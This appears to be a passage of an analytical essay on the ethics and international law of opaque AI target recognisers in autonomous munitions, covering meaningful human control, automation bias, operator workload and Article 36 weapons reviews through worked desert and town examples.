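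Some defence ethicists would treat both as desirable but not strictly necessary, and would accept that for some systems the appropriate level of understanding is zero. Their first argument is that greater accuracy prevents deaths, while an explanation only helps people understand an error after it has happened. This is a serious point when the more accurate system is the opaque one, but it undervalues explanations. If 500 munitions share the flaw that killed the lorry driver, understanding one error may prevent many others.

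They also argue that an enemy could use a leaked explanation to deceive the weapon, and that having no explanation removes this risk. But an enemy who captures a munition can test its recogniser on altered images without an explanation, and might find a flaw that the developers don't know about.

Their remaining argument is that users come to trust a system that keeps giving the right answers, whether or not anyone can explain those answers. This is probably true. Patriot crews worked in a culture that, in Hawley's words, emphasised "trusting the system without question", which made them less likely to notice the system's mistakes. Only testing can show whether users are right to trust a weapon.

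Even these ethicists see a difficulty with weapons that devise their own tactics. The law permits decoys and camouflage but forbids killing an enemy by pretending to surrender. If a weapon learned to deceive, its developers would need to understand how it did so to keep it within the law. The munition's frozen recogniser does not devise tactics, so it does not raise this problem.

For the munition, a reasonable minimum would be a record that survives the explosion and a preserved copy of the recogniser that independent investigators can test with the original images and altered versions of them. Developers can provide both even if they cannot interpret the recogniser's weights. If the weapon will search among civilians, they should also have to show that they tried an interpretable model and how many more wrong attacks it made than the opaque one.

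## Keeping the weapon under human control

The main reply to the demand for explanations is that people need not understand how the weapon recognises targets if they control what it can do. A commander may not know why a munition that hunts armoured vehicles mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a tank. But if she can refuse the attack, call it off in time or keep the munition away from roads with lorries, she can prevent the mistake from killing anyone. If the reply is right, developers have to build a weapon that people can restrain, but they need not foresee when it will attack wrongly.

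### What meaningful human control requires

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013 and called for such control over each attack. "Meaningful" excludes token involvement, such as a soldier pressing a button whenever a light comes on. In a 2016 briefing paper for government delegates, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out what meaningful control would require.

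*Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, by the political theorist Schwarz, summarises what most definitions of meaningful human control include. Under these definitions, operators must make a conscious decision to use the weapon, knowing enough about the target, the system and the surroundings. They must also be trained and have a chance to intervene in time. The system itself must be predictable, transparent, reliable and properly tested.

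If this list is taken literally, the reply fails, because the list makes transparency part of control. But transparency is probably on the list because it helps people predict what a weapon will do and know when to step in. If people could do both without transparency, it is hard to see what control they would lack. The more serious problem is that the other requirements are vague. Schwarz notes that nobody has made clear what they mean for systems that take over more and more of the decision.

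### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact form in 2018. As Devitt explains, they started from "guidance control", a concept that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had used to say when people are morally responsible for their actions. People have guidance control over an action if they can reason about it beforehand, can change course for ethical reasons, and decide by their own way of thinking, free of coercion and manipulation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for controlling a machine:

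- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed.
- **Tracing:** the system's actions trace back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch a screen, so a weapon could be under meaningful human control while nobody supervises it.

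The reasons for attacking a vehicle include that it belongs to the enemy, that its crew is still fighting and that there is no ambulance beside it, but the munition's recogniser responds only to patterns in pixels. If it identifies tanks by the mud around them, it seems to track the right reasons until the tanks drive onto asphalt. To actually track those reasons, the munition must also not attack if a tractor is in the same mud instead of a tank. Testers can check this for every substitution they think of, but because the recogniser is opaque, they can't show that it holds for the others.

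Soldiers can have reasons not to shoot that do not appear in any list of lawful targets. Devitt retells a story from the writer Paul Scharre, who served in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, but a weapon programmed to kill might lawfully have done so. Devitt also cites the critics Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey, who argue that autonomous weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adapt when morally relevant features of their surroundings change.

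The munition cannot track the relevant reasons by itself, but people can do part of the tracking for it. A commander who keeps the search box away from a town makes the munition's behaviour depend on where civilians live, even though the recogniser cannot detect a civilian. This works only for reasons she knows at launch and that stay the same for the next forty minutes. If a tank crew tries to surrender half an hour after launch, nobody is there to respond.

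Devitt compares an expert archer, who waits for a lull in the wind, with a novice who shoots rashly. The longer the arrow flies, the less control either has over where it lands. It would seem just to her for a missile to abort its own attack if a child walked into the target building, but she asks whether a weapon that adapts in this way would still be under meaningful human control. Such a weapon could at least come closer to meeting the tracking condition, because it would respond to a reason that an ordinary missile does not respond to. Its developers would then need a recogniser that reliably detects children, and they would have to test that recogniser too.

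Whether an opaque weapon can meet the tracing condition depends on what counts as understanding it. If someone has to follow the recogniser's reasoning, no weapon with a large learned recogniser qualifies. A more plausible requirement is that someone knows what the weapon attacks, how often it is wrong and in which conditions, which people can know about a well-tested weapon. But engineers and commanders usually each know only part of this. If rain doubles the error rate, for example, a wrong attack in the rain traces back to someone with enough understanding only if one person knew before the launch both that rain has this effect and that it was going to rain. Developers can make this more likely by training commanders, describing the weapon's limits honestly in manuals and adding launch software that compares the weather forecast with the tested conditions.

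### Approval, supervision and limits

Wood and Rebera distinguish systems with a human in the loop, which cannot complete their task until a person approves, from systems with a human on the loop, which carry on unless a supervisor intervenes. A commander can also control the weapon before launch by limiting what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times.

| Means of control | What it requires | Main cost |
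|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | A radio link and time to check | No attacks when the link fails or the operator is busy |
| Supervision with a power to stop | A radio link and a delay before impact | Any mistake the operator misses goes ahead |
| Limits set beforehand | Knowledge of where and how the weapon errs | No correction after launch |

Requiring a person to approve every attack gives people the most control, but a munition that works this way is no longer a lethal autonomous weapon. Its developers have avoided the moral problem by building a different kind of weapon, and have given up much of what armies want from autonomy, which is a weapon that still works when the enemy jams its radio.

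Both approval and supervision take up an operator's time. Suppose that one operator looks after eight munitions, that each raises one alert a minute, and that a proper check takes 20 seconds. Every minute then brings

8 × 20 = 160 seconds

of work, and the operator has 60. She can check three of the eight alerts. If she divides her time equally, each alert gets 7.5 seconds, which may be enough to notice a red cross on a roof but not to ask whether a friendly unit is nearby.

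Even three munitions are too many for one operator if the alerts come at random moments, because their alerts take up all her time and the backlog keeps growing. With two, an alert waits about 20 seconds on average before she gets to it.

The fate of the other five alerts depends on how the munition is set to act when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose many such launches produce 1,000 alerts, 100 of them false. The operator checks 375 alerts, catches 90 percent of the false ones in that group, and never rejects a real target.

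| Arrangement | Right attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 900 | 100 |
| Supervision: unchecked attacks go ahead | 900 | about 66 |
| Approval: unchecked attacks do not go ahead | about 338 | about 4 |

An overloaded supervisor prevents only a third of the wrong attacks. Requiring approval prevents nearly all of them but also loses most of the real targets, at least until the munitions find them again. A commander who is losing a battle will be tempted to let unchecked attacks go ahead, but she could instead assign more operators. Three operators could check all eight alerts if the alerts were evenly spaced, and supervision and approval would then each result in 900 right attacks and 10 wrong ones.

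Supervision also requires a delay before the strike. If the munition dives and hits within ten seconds of an alert, a 20-second check will finish too late to stop it. Developers can make the munition circle for half a minute before it dives, but this gives the enemy time to hide or to shoot it down.

Limits set beforehand need neither a radio link nor an operator. Suppose there are ten civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the recogniser mistakes 1 in 1,000 of them for a tank. Over the full box of 25 square kilometres, the chance that a munition takes at least one of the 250 vehicles for a target is

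1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

or 22 percent. In a box of two kilometres by two, with 40 vehicles, it is about 4 percent. A shorter search helps in the same way, since fewer vehicles drive into the box. Restricting the number of attacks protects against flaws that all copies share. An army that launches 20 munitions and inspects what they hit before it launches more risks 20 wrong attacks from a flaw that might otherwise have caused 500. These limits have military costs, because tanks drive out of small boxes and an inspection behind enemy lines may be impossible.

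The reply is strongest when it relies on limits, because ordinary, readable software can enforce most of them however opaque the recogniser is. But somebody has to decide how strict the limits should be, and Wood and Rebera say that this requires at least a minimal understanding of how the system works, which mistakes it might make and how severe they would be. They say that a commander without that understanding should not deploy the system. She needs to know very little to use it in an empty desert, but over farmland she needs the error rate for that farmland to decide whether to confine the weapon to 25 square kilometres or four. Control can therefore replace much of the explanation that critics demand, but the commander still has to be able to foresee the system's mistakes.

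### How well people supervise

The calculations above assume an operator who catches 90 percent of the false alerts she checks. Real operators may do worse because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It leads people to follow wrong recommendations and to overlook a danger because no alarm went off. Some people have the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

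In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a survey experiment to test for over-reliance on algorithms and aversion to them. The sample was 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the adviser was said to be.

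The experiment compared people whose backgrounds already differed, without training anyone, so it does not establish that a short course on AI is worse than none. But it gives armies a reason to test operators after training instead of assuming that any training helps.

The earlier experiment tested members of the public, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a tiny course bonus. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets were less prone to both kinds of error and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

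This is encouraging, but the cadets differed from the public in more than their training. They volunteered, and they answered nearly two years or more after the comparison group, during which many people became much more familiar with AI. They were also taking a survey, not supervising a munition about to dive after hours of boredom. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

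They also cite a review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So improving a weapon's recogniser may make its supervisor worse at catching its mistakes. If 1 alert in 1,000 is false and each check takes 20 seconds, an operator who works without a break meets a false alert about once every five and a half hours, and few people would still be checking carefully by then. Developers could insert false alerts to keep operators attentive and measure how many they catch, but checking these would take time away from real alerts.

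Overruling the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Giving people the power to intervene prevents wrong attacks only if they are right more often than the machine when its assessment differs from theirs.

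### Measuring the operator's share

An operator may have the last word and still make almost no difference. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure her influence. They use entropy, which expresses uncertainty about an outcome in bits. If an attack is as likely as not, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If it is certain to happen, or certain not to, the uncertainty is 0. For a weapon that classifies an object before a person decides whether to attack it,

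human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here *Y* is the recogniser's classification and *Z* is whether the attack happens. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the attack, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The human share is 0 if the classification alone determines whether the munition attacks, and 1 if the classification makes no difference.

Suppose the recogniser classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator follows the classification 95 percent of the time, whichever it is. H(Z) is then 1 bit, and

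H(Z | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

The human share is therefore 29 percent. It would be 72 percent if she followed the recogniser 80 percent of the time, and 8 percent if she followed it 99 percent of the time.

Douer and Meyer then calculated the operator's share for an imaginary autonomous weapon, assuming that she is perfectly rational, knows how capable the machine is and can always overrule it. Her share depended most on how well she and the machine could each tell targets from other objects. When the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of this ability, was more than twice hers, her share fell below 20 percent. When the two were equally sensitive, it was 40 to 60 percent if their sensitivity was high and 60 to 80 percent if it was low. She also had more influence when she and the machine's designers differed greatly on how bad a mistake would be, because she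 then had reason to overrule the machine even when it was better at identifying targets.

In this model, approval and supervision can give the operator the same share. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. But their model leaves out time, which matters in the example of the eight munitions. With enough operators, approval and supervision produce the same results, but with one operator, approval leads to about 4 wrong attacks and supervision to about 66.

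The share also doesn't measure how well an operator controls the weapon. An operator who ignores the recogniser and tosses a coin has a share of 100 percent, while one who carefully checks every alert and finds them all correct has a share of 0, even though she would have stopped a wrong attack. The share is more useful as a warning. If tests suggest that 100 of 1,000 alerts were false and the operator refused none of them, she was not controlling the weapon.

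### Speed, screens and moral agency

Schwarz doubts that people can be morally in control of AI-enabled weapons, even with more operators. She rejects the common view that a weapon is a neutral tool whose user stays in charge. Their operators work inside a network of sensors, software and screens, which influences what they notice and how they reason. To act as moral agents, operators need to know enough, foresee the outcome to some degree, and make their own decision. She argues that these systems weaken all three conditions.

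Schwarz draws on Sharkey to distinguish slow, deliberate reasoning from the automatic kind that people use for routine tasks. When people reason automatically, they set doubt aside, fit fragments of information into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. The faster a system works, the more its operators rely on this kind of reasoning. They may also treat the machine as an expert. Schwarz cites a 2017 thesis in which Ilse Verdiesen found that military personnel in particular perceive a kind of mind in autonomous weapons. Training and experience might correct such habits, but engineers keep updating the software, so operators' understanding of it soon becomes outdated.

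Opacity makes a machine's recommendation harder to challenge. Operators who know a human commander's background and prejudices may suspect that an order unfairly endangers people with darker skin, but they have no comparable way to suspect such a bias when they see only a box around a target. Schwarz points to studies in which driverless-car software was worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. The machine's speed then removes the operator's chance to think about the recommendation. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that when a machine is faster than its makers, "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". Schwarz fears that soldiers who only pick from a machine's suggestions will gradually lose the ability to make moral decisions about killing. She still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept, because it secures a minimum of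 human involvement.

Schwarz's argument is convincing for an operator with 7.5 seconds per alert. It is weaker for a commander who sets limits the evening before and has time to deliberate and ask the engineers about the training images. The argument also applies to weapons without AI. Gunners have long fired at coordinates without seeing the people there, and critics could say that distance had already weakened their moral agency. Schwarz could accept this and reply that it is a further reason not to weaken it more. How much AI weakens moral agency is partly an empirical question, and the limited results for the West Point cadets suggest that a bad outcome is not inevitable.

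### Commanding in advance

If people cannot think fast enough during an attack, they could make their decisions beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests replacing constant control with command, in which a person authorises actions in advance and answers for them. She bases this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous weapon after long preparation with experts, simulations and exercises. The simulations would slow down fast systems so that people could follow each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as submarines on long patrols, so that people would not lose interest.

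For the munition, the commander might watch its test dives at a tenth of their speed, discuss the mistakes with the engineers, and sign a directive that forbids attacks after dusk, in rain or within a kilometre of a village. In Devitt's view, she can be responsible for what follows only if she decided freely, had the relevant facts and was capable of judging them. If a manufacturer or a superior gave her partial information to get her signature, she does not meet these conditions. She must also answer for what the system fails to do, for instance if an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat without helping.

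Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model, since a wealth of evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and conversations beforehand rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. She advises anyone who wants to deploy autonomous systems in confusing surroundings to take these failures seriously. She responds that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for, and that the machine will not later revise the agreement.

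That reliability has a drawback, because the munition will carry out its instructions even when they do not fit the situation, whereas a doctor who notices the problem can ask the family. The medical comparison also leaves out the people at risk, since a commander signs for whoever is inside the box, while patients sign only for themselves. A directive can deal only with conditions that somebody has thought of. If nobody knows that the recogniser responds to pipes on lorries, the commander will not mention them in the directive, however long the preparation. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy ethical and legal concerns.

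### Trained judgment and handlers

Wood and Rebera rely on the person instead of a document. They believe that experienced soldiers notice what matters in a situation in ways that no rule can capture, and that they can apply the same skill to the weapon itself, learning to recognise when it is near its limits. But fatigue, stress and too many decisions use up a person's judgment, so they would have a commander turn to an opaque system only when her own judgment is about to fail. If her judgment could be measured on a scale from 100 to 0, she should finish the day close to 0, because anything left over means that she delegated too much. Superiors should take the decision to use such a system away from officers who lack the character or experience for it.

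This is a useful defence against delegating out of convenience. But it requires commanders to assess themselves accurately when they are exhausted, and exhausted people often fail to notice how badly they are deciding. A commander who ends the day near 0 also has nothing left for supervising the weapon or calling it back. Wood and Rebera recognise that automation bias can distort a commander's view of the risks of delegating. They also admit that they have no sure remedy if soldiers always hand over the same task first and gradually forget how to do it.

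Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, wants soldiers to work with opaque weapons as a handler works with a combat dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and is responsible for what it does off the lead. Soldiers should learn what data the weapon uses, try to trick or break it, and be present while engineers train it. They should go with it into the field, help investigate its failures, and have a say in its retraining. The weapon's handler should stop any attack that they think would endanger too many civilians.

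The proposal would improve development even if the comparison with dogs were wrong. One person would have both the engineers' knowledge of the images and the soldiers' knowledge of the ground, as tracing requires. Someone who has spent months trying to fool the recogniser will also find errors that its designers missed.

Wood calls his account a sketch and lists several ways in which machines differ from dogs. One mistake can spread through a whole network of weapons, and machines fail for different reasons, such as bad data instead of fear. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines, and Wood mentions one who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the software, which can be moved from one expendable body to another.

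A handler can read a dog's state from its posture and ears, but the munition's recogniser provides only a score, and the handler may not receive even that after launch. The handler also needs time to become familiar with the munition, and each retraining would in effect replace it with a different one that looks the same.

Developers could test how much familiarity with the weapon helps handlers predict its mistakes. They could show 200 new scenes to handlers and to soldiers who have only read the manual, and ask both groups which ones the recogniser will get wrong. They would have to repeat the comparison after each retraining. If the handlers did no better than the other group, their instinct about the weapon would be no reason to widen its limits.

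## Reviewing the weapon under international humanitarian law

Commanders cannot set whatever limits they like, because international humanitarian law forbids some weapons and restricts the use of all others. The rules that matter most for opaque weapons are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty applies to the munition that hunts armoured vehicles as it does to any other weapon, although it mentions neither autonomy nor opacity. Before bringing it into service, a state that has joined the treaty must find out whether it could use the munition lawfully.

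### The rules and the states they bind

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty, known as weapons review, begins during research and applies to states that buy weapons as well as those that make them. Military lawyers usually conduct the review with help from engineers. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so they need not foresee every way someone might misuse it. Their government need not publish the findings.

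Reviewers compare the weapon with the rules on attacks in Additional Protocol I. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the Protocol requires. It also contains the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

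Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not. They are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Most governments and lawyers accept distinction, proportionality, the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the main precautions as customary law, though the United States disputes some details. Whether customary law also requires states to review new weapons is less settled. The United States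 has reviewed its new weapons since the 1970s but treats this as its own policy. According to a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 talks, Türkiye accepted a paragraph on legal reviews only on the understanding that each state would conduct them in line with its own obligations. A state outside the Protocol may claim that it can skip the review, but it must still obey the customary rules against which the weapon would have been reviewed.

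The Protocol also leaves a gap because Article 36 binds states but not companies, so a company can sell the munition without asking whether its use would be lawful. States can fill this gap when they buy weapons. A summary by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) with the documents of the 2026 talks, describes procurement as the phase in which states conduct legal reviews and specify how people will interact with a weapon. A ministry could refuse to sign a contract until the company hands over its test results.

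### Unlawful by nature or in a particular use

A weapon is unlawful by nature if no normal use of it could comply with the law. A contagious germ is an example, because nobody can confine it to soldiers. For most weapons, lawfulness depends on where and how people use them.

In May 1995, during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb. The international tribunal that tried their leader, Milan Martić, found in 2007 that the rockets could not hit specific targets in the city from that distance. At their maximum range of 50 kilometres, they could land about a kilometre from the aim point. The judges relied on the rocket's characteristics and the range in that attack, and did not need to know why any particular rocket landed where it did.

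Opacity does not make the munition unlawful by nature either, as long as it has some normal use in which it attacks only military objectives. The American lawyer Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that even a weapon unable to tell civilians from soldiers could be lawful in a place with no civilians. He reads the rule correctly, but this means that a review depends heavily on the use that a government writes down. If the buyer intends to use a munition in villages, reviewers should not approve it just because it would harm no civilians in a desert.

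The words "specific military objective" are harder to interpret. The munition's users choose an area and a type of target, but not a particular tank. If the law required them to choose the tank, nearly every weapon that selects its own targets would be unlawful, including naval guns that shoot down missiles. States have used such guns for decades without treating them as unlawful, so the law more plausibly allows a weapon to select among several objects if all of them are military.

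Sari shows why this does not settle the matter. He divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and picking out the actual person or object to attack. Because the duty concerns the object that the weapon will actually hit, he concludes that users cannot fully fulfil this duty when they activate the weapon. For the munition, engineers can assess the recogniser's reliability months ahead, and a commander can establish before launch that all armoured vehicles in the box belong to the enemy. But only the recogniser gathers the last information and picks out the vehicle. People can rely on it for these last steps if they have good evidence that it works in those surroundings.

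### Foresight without explanation

The table lists what people have to know under each rule before an attack.

| Rule | What somebody has to foresee |
|---|---|
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Whether the weapon's normal use would break the law |
| Distinction (Articles 48 and 51) | Whether it will attack only military objectives in the place of use |
| Limits on effects (Article 51) | How far its blast, fire and fragments may reach, and how often it may attack |
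| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | How much civilian harm to expect, and for what military advantage |
| Choice of weapon (Article 57) | Whether another available weapon would harm fewer civilians |

A commander complies with the law if she has a well-founded expectation of what the munition will do. A measured error rate can provide one, even if nobody knows why the recogniser gives one vehicle a score of 0.94 and another 0.35. She cannot excuse having no expectation by saying that the weapon is opaque, because Article 57 obliges her to do what is feasible to find out.

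The rule on choice of weapon concerns civilian harm. A commander who can choose between an opaque recogniser and an interpretable one must therefore use whichever would kill fewer civilians, where feasible. The rule does not favour the interpretable one merely because she understands it.

Opacity still matters to the lawyers because they need reason to believe that a test result applies to the intended use. Without an explanation of how the recogniser works, they can only keep the intended use close to the test conditions.

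### A review for open desert

Suppose a ministry first proposes to use the munition in open desert by day. The search box is five kilometres by five and contains no road, camp or settlement. An enemy tank unit is known to be inside. The munition searches for up to forty minutes without a radio link, and its developers have tested it in similar desert. Reviewers who prefer ready-made cases can use UNIDIR's field manual, which UNODA describes as a catalogue of realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with questions about the law.

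**Its users can mostly direct it at military targets**, because nearly every vehicle in the box belongs to the enemy army, so most of the recogniser's mistakes would at worst waste a munition. But even if the recogniser correctly identifies an armoured vehicle, the attack would be unlawful if the vehicle is an armoured ambulance, which the law protects, or a tank whose crew are surrendering. The reviewers should therefore ask for separate tests on vehicles with a red cross or red crescent, and ask what the munition does when a crew climbs out with their hands up. If it does nothing different, commanders need to know that before they choose it.

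**Can the munition's effects be limited?** It has a small warhead that explodes once, far from any civilian. But if it finds no tank in forty minutes, it has to come down, and unless it disarms its warhead first, it may kill a herder who finds it a year later.

**Who judges proportionality, and for how long does the judgment hold?** The commander judges it before launch. The judgment is easy while the desert is empty, but it rests on her last look at the area. If civilian vehicles drive into the box at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, the chance that at least one has arrived *t* minutes after she looked is

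1 − exp(−λ*t*)

With one vehicle every 200 minutes, λ is 0.005 per minute. If she looks just before launch, the chance that a vehicle arrives during the forty minutes is about 18 percent. If her latest aerial photograph is already six hours old at launch, the chance that a vehicle has arrived since the photograph was taken is 83 percent, though that vehicle may also have left.

A civilian vehicle that arrives during the search will not necessarily be attacked. If the chance of one arriving in a forty-minute search is about 0.2, and the recogniser mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a tank, the chance of a wrong attack is roughly 0.2 × 0.001, or 1 in 5,000. A commander could reasonably accept this risk for a good chance of destroying a tank. The risk would be harder to accept if the one vehicle that used the route each afternoon were a school bus.

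The munition has no radio link, so nobody can cancel the attack after launch. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, but a shell is in the air for about a minute, while the munition may circle for forty. In that time a drone pilot might see a convoy of refugees entering the search area and have no way to stop the search. The duty to cancel an attack is of little use if the designers have left out the means to do it. Reviewers could accept a munition without a radio link for short searches of empty, well-watched ground, but for longer searches they should ask why it has none.

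With these restrictions, the desert use could pass the review, even though neither the engineers nor the lawyers can read the recogniser's weights.

### A review for a town

Now the ministry proposes to use the same munition over a town. The search area again covers 25 square kilometres. There are two enemy tanks in it and 4,000 civilian vehicles that the camera can see. As before, the recogniser mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a tank. It finds 95 percent of real ones. The expected numbers of objects that would trigger an attack are therefore

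civilian vehicles: 4,000 × 0.001 = 4

tanks: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

If the munition comes across them in random order, it will dive on a civilian vehicle nearly two times in three. The Protocol does not give an error rate at which a weapon becomes one that its users "cannot" direct at a military objective. But this munition would hit civilian vehicles more often than tanks, and it is hard to see how a review could approve it.

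If a much better recogniser mistook only 1 civilian vehicle in 100,000 for a target, about 2 percent of its attacks would be on civilian vehicles. To show an error rate this low by the rule of three, the developers would need to test it on about 300,000 different civilian vehicles without a mistake, in streets like those of the town. Distinction in a town is therefore possible in principle, but showing it would take far more evidence than the desert use.

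The weapon's effects are harder to limit in a town than in the desert. Suppose the explosion can kill anyone within ten metres, an area of about 314 square metres. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 1.6 people on average, though walls would protect some of them. But if the tank had stopped beside a crowded bus stop, thirty people might be within range. The recogniser detects only armoured vehicles, not bus stops or the people at them.

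The commander cannot take account of it either, because at launch she does not know where the munition will find a tank. She could argue that the expected harm is the average, 1.6 people, and that this is not excessive for destroying a tank. Whether she may use the average depends on what counts as the attack. If the attack is the launch, her judgment of the expected harm covers the whole flight. If the attack is the dive, nobody has judged whether the harm at that bus stop would be excessive.

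The Protocol gives some support to the view that the dive counts. Article 51 forbids armies from bombarding a town as if several separate military objectives in it were a single one. Although the rule was written for bombardment, its purpose is to stop armies from judging a whole town at once when they could judge each target, which applies to the munition too. Sari's argument about verification, which concerns the object actually hit, also supports this view. In the desert the dispute makes little difference, because the expected civilian harm is close to zero wherever the tank is.

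The commander's information also goes out of date much sooner. If three civilian vehicles a minute drive into the area, the chance that a new one has arrived passes 5 percent after about one second, compared with ten minutes in the desert. She can still forecast ordinary traffic, but not a funeral procession or a queue for water.

Somebody has to be able to cancel the attack, because much may become apparent after launch. This requires a radio link, an operator with time to look, and software that ends the search when the link fails.

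| Question | Open desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Can users direct attacks at military targets? | Yes, if they know that no ambulances or other protected vehicles are there | No, at the present error rate |
| Can they limit the effects? | Yes, if the warhead becomes safe after the search | Only if they know where the tank is |
| Who judges proportionality? | The commander, before launch | Nobody, for the place where the tank turns out to be |
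| How long does the judgment hold? | Minutes or hours, depending on traffic | Seconds for what is on the street |
| Who can cancel? | Nobody, which may be acceptable for short searches | An operator, if the link works |

Article 57 requires armies to warn civilians where circumstances permit, but old and sick people often stay behind when told to leave a town, and they remain civilians. If the ministry relied on such a warning, it would have to show that the streets were empty, and its case would then resemble the desert one.

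### What a weapon would need to pass

The two reviews lead to five conditions for approving an opaque weapon that selects its own targets:

1. Its targets are a kind of object that is nearly always military, and the developers have separately tested it on protected objects that look similar.
2. The approval covers only surroundings in which they have measured how often it attacks wrongly, and commanders receive those figures.
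3. Commanders have recent enough information about civilians to judge the expected harm for the whole search.
4. Ordinary, readable software keeps the weapon within its area and time limit and makes the warhead safe afterwards.
5. Where civilians may be present, somebody can stop an attack in time, and the weapon stops searching if it loses contact.

The weapon can meet all five without anyone explaining how its recogniser works. But opacity makes trials in new surroundings expensive. It also affects the tests on similar objects, because developers who don't know what the recogniser responds to may not think to test the right ones.

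Article 36 concerns use in "some or all circumstances", so reviewers can approve the munition for the desert and refuse it for towns. The restriction then has to reach the commander. If it is recorded only in a lawyer's file, it will not stop a unit in trouble from launching over a town, so the ministry should put it in the manual and, if possible, in the software.

Philosopher Kate Conroy, who published her proposal for advance control directives under the name Devitt, thinks reinforcing weapons reviews is the easiest way to improve compliance. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, suggests setting requirements for industry and including legally relevant facts in the weapon's tests. She believes developers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable in a narrow range of lawful behaviour, as they have done with close-in naval guns. She also warns that what is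 "predictable enough" is probably subjective and depends on a military's objectives. The worked review supports her warning, because two ministries with the same test results could disagree about whether one wrong attack in 5,000 searches is acceptable, and neither would have to disclose how it decided.

Conroy also doubts that a focus on predictability would prevent the worst outcomes, because people planned some of the most shocking harms involving AI and the software did exactly what they asked. It is true that a weapons review will not stop a commander who wants to hit civilians, but it can stop a ministry from issuing a munition that would lead a commander to hit them unintentionally.

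### What retraining does to an earlier review

A review of an ordinary shell can remain valid for decades, but a review of the munition depends on how one particular set of weights performed in tests. Once retraining replaces those weights, the reviewers' evidence is about a recogniser that the army no longer uses, even though the legal rules and the munition's appearance have not changed.

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not specify how much a weapon has to change to count as new. States usually review a weapon again if a modification significantly alters what it does. Adding lorries to the recogniser's list of targets would clearly require a new review. A routine update meant only to reduce mistakes is a less clear case, because the weapon's purpose stays the same but it may make different mistakes. It is sensible to repeat the review if the change could alter any answer in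 the first one. If the recogniser is opaque, the engineers cannot rule this out by reading the new weights, so they have to run the trials again.

A full review after every update may be impossible. If a review takes six months and engineers release new weights every three weeks, they will have released eight newer versions by the time the lawyers finish. An army could instead separate the legal decision from the technical check. The lawyers would approve a target, a set of surroundings, a maximum rate of wrong attacks and a test procedure. Engineers could then issue each new version if it passed that test with fresh images, and the lawyers would review the weapon again only if a version failed or somebody wanted to change the target or the surroundings.

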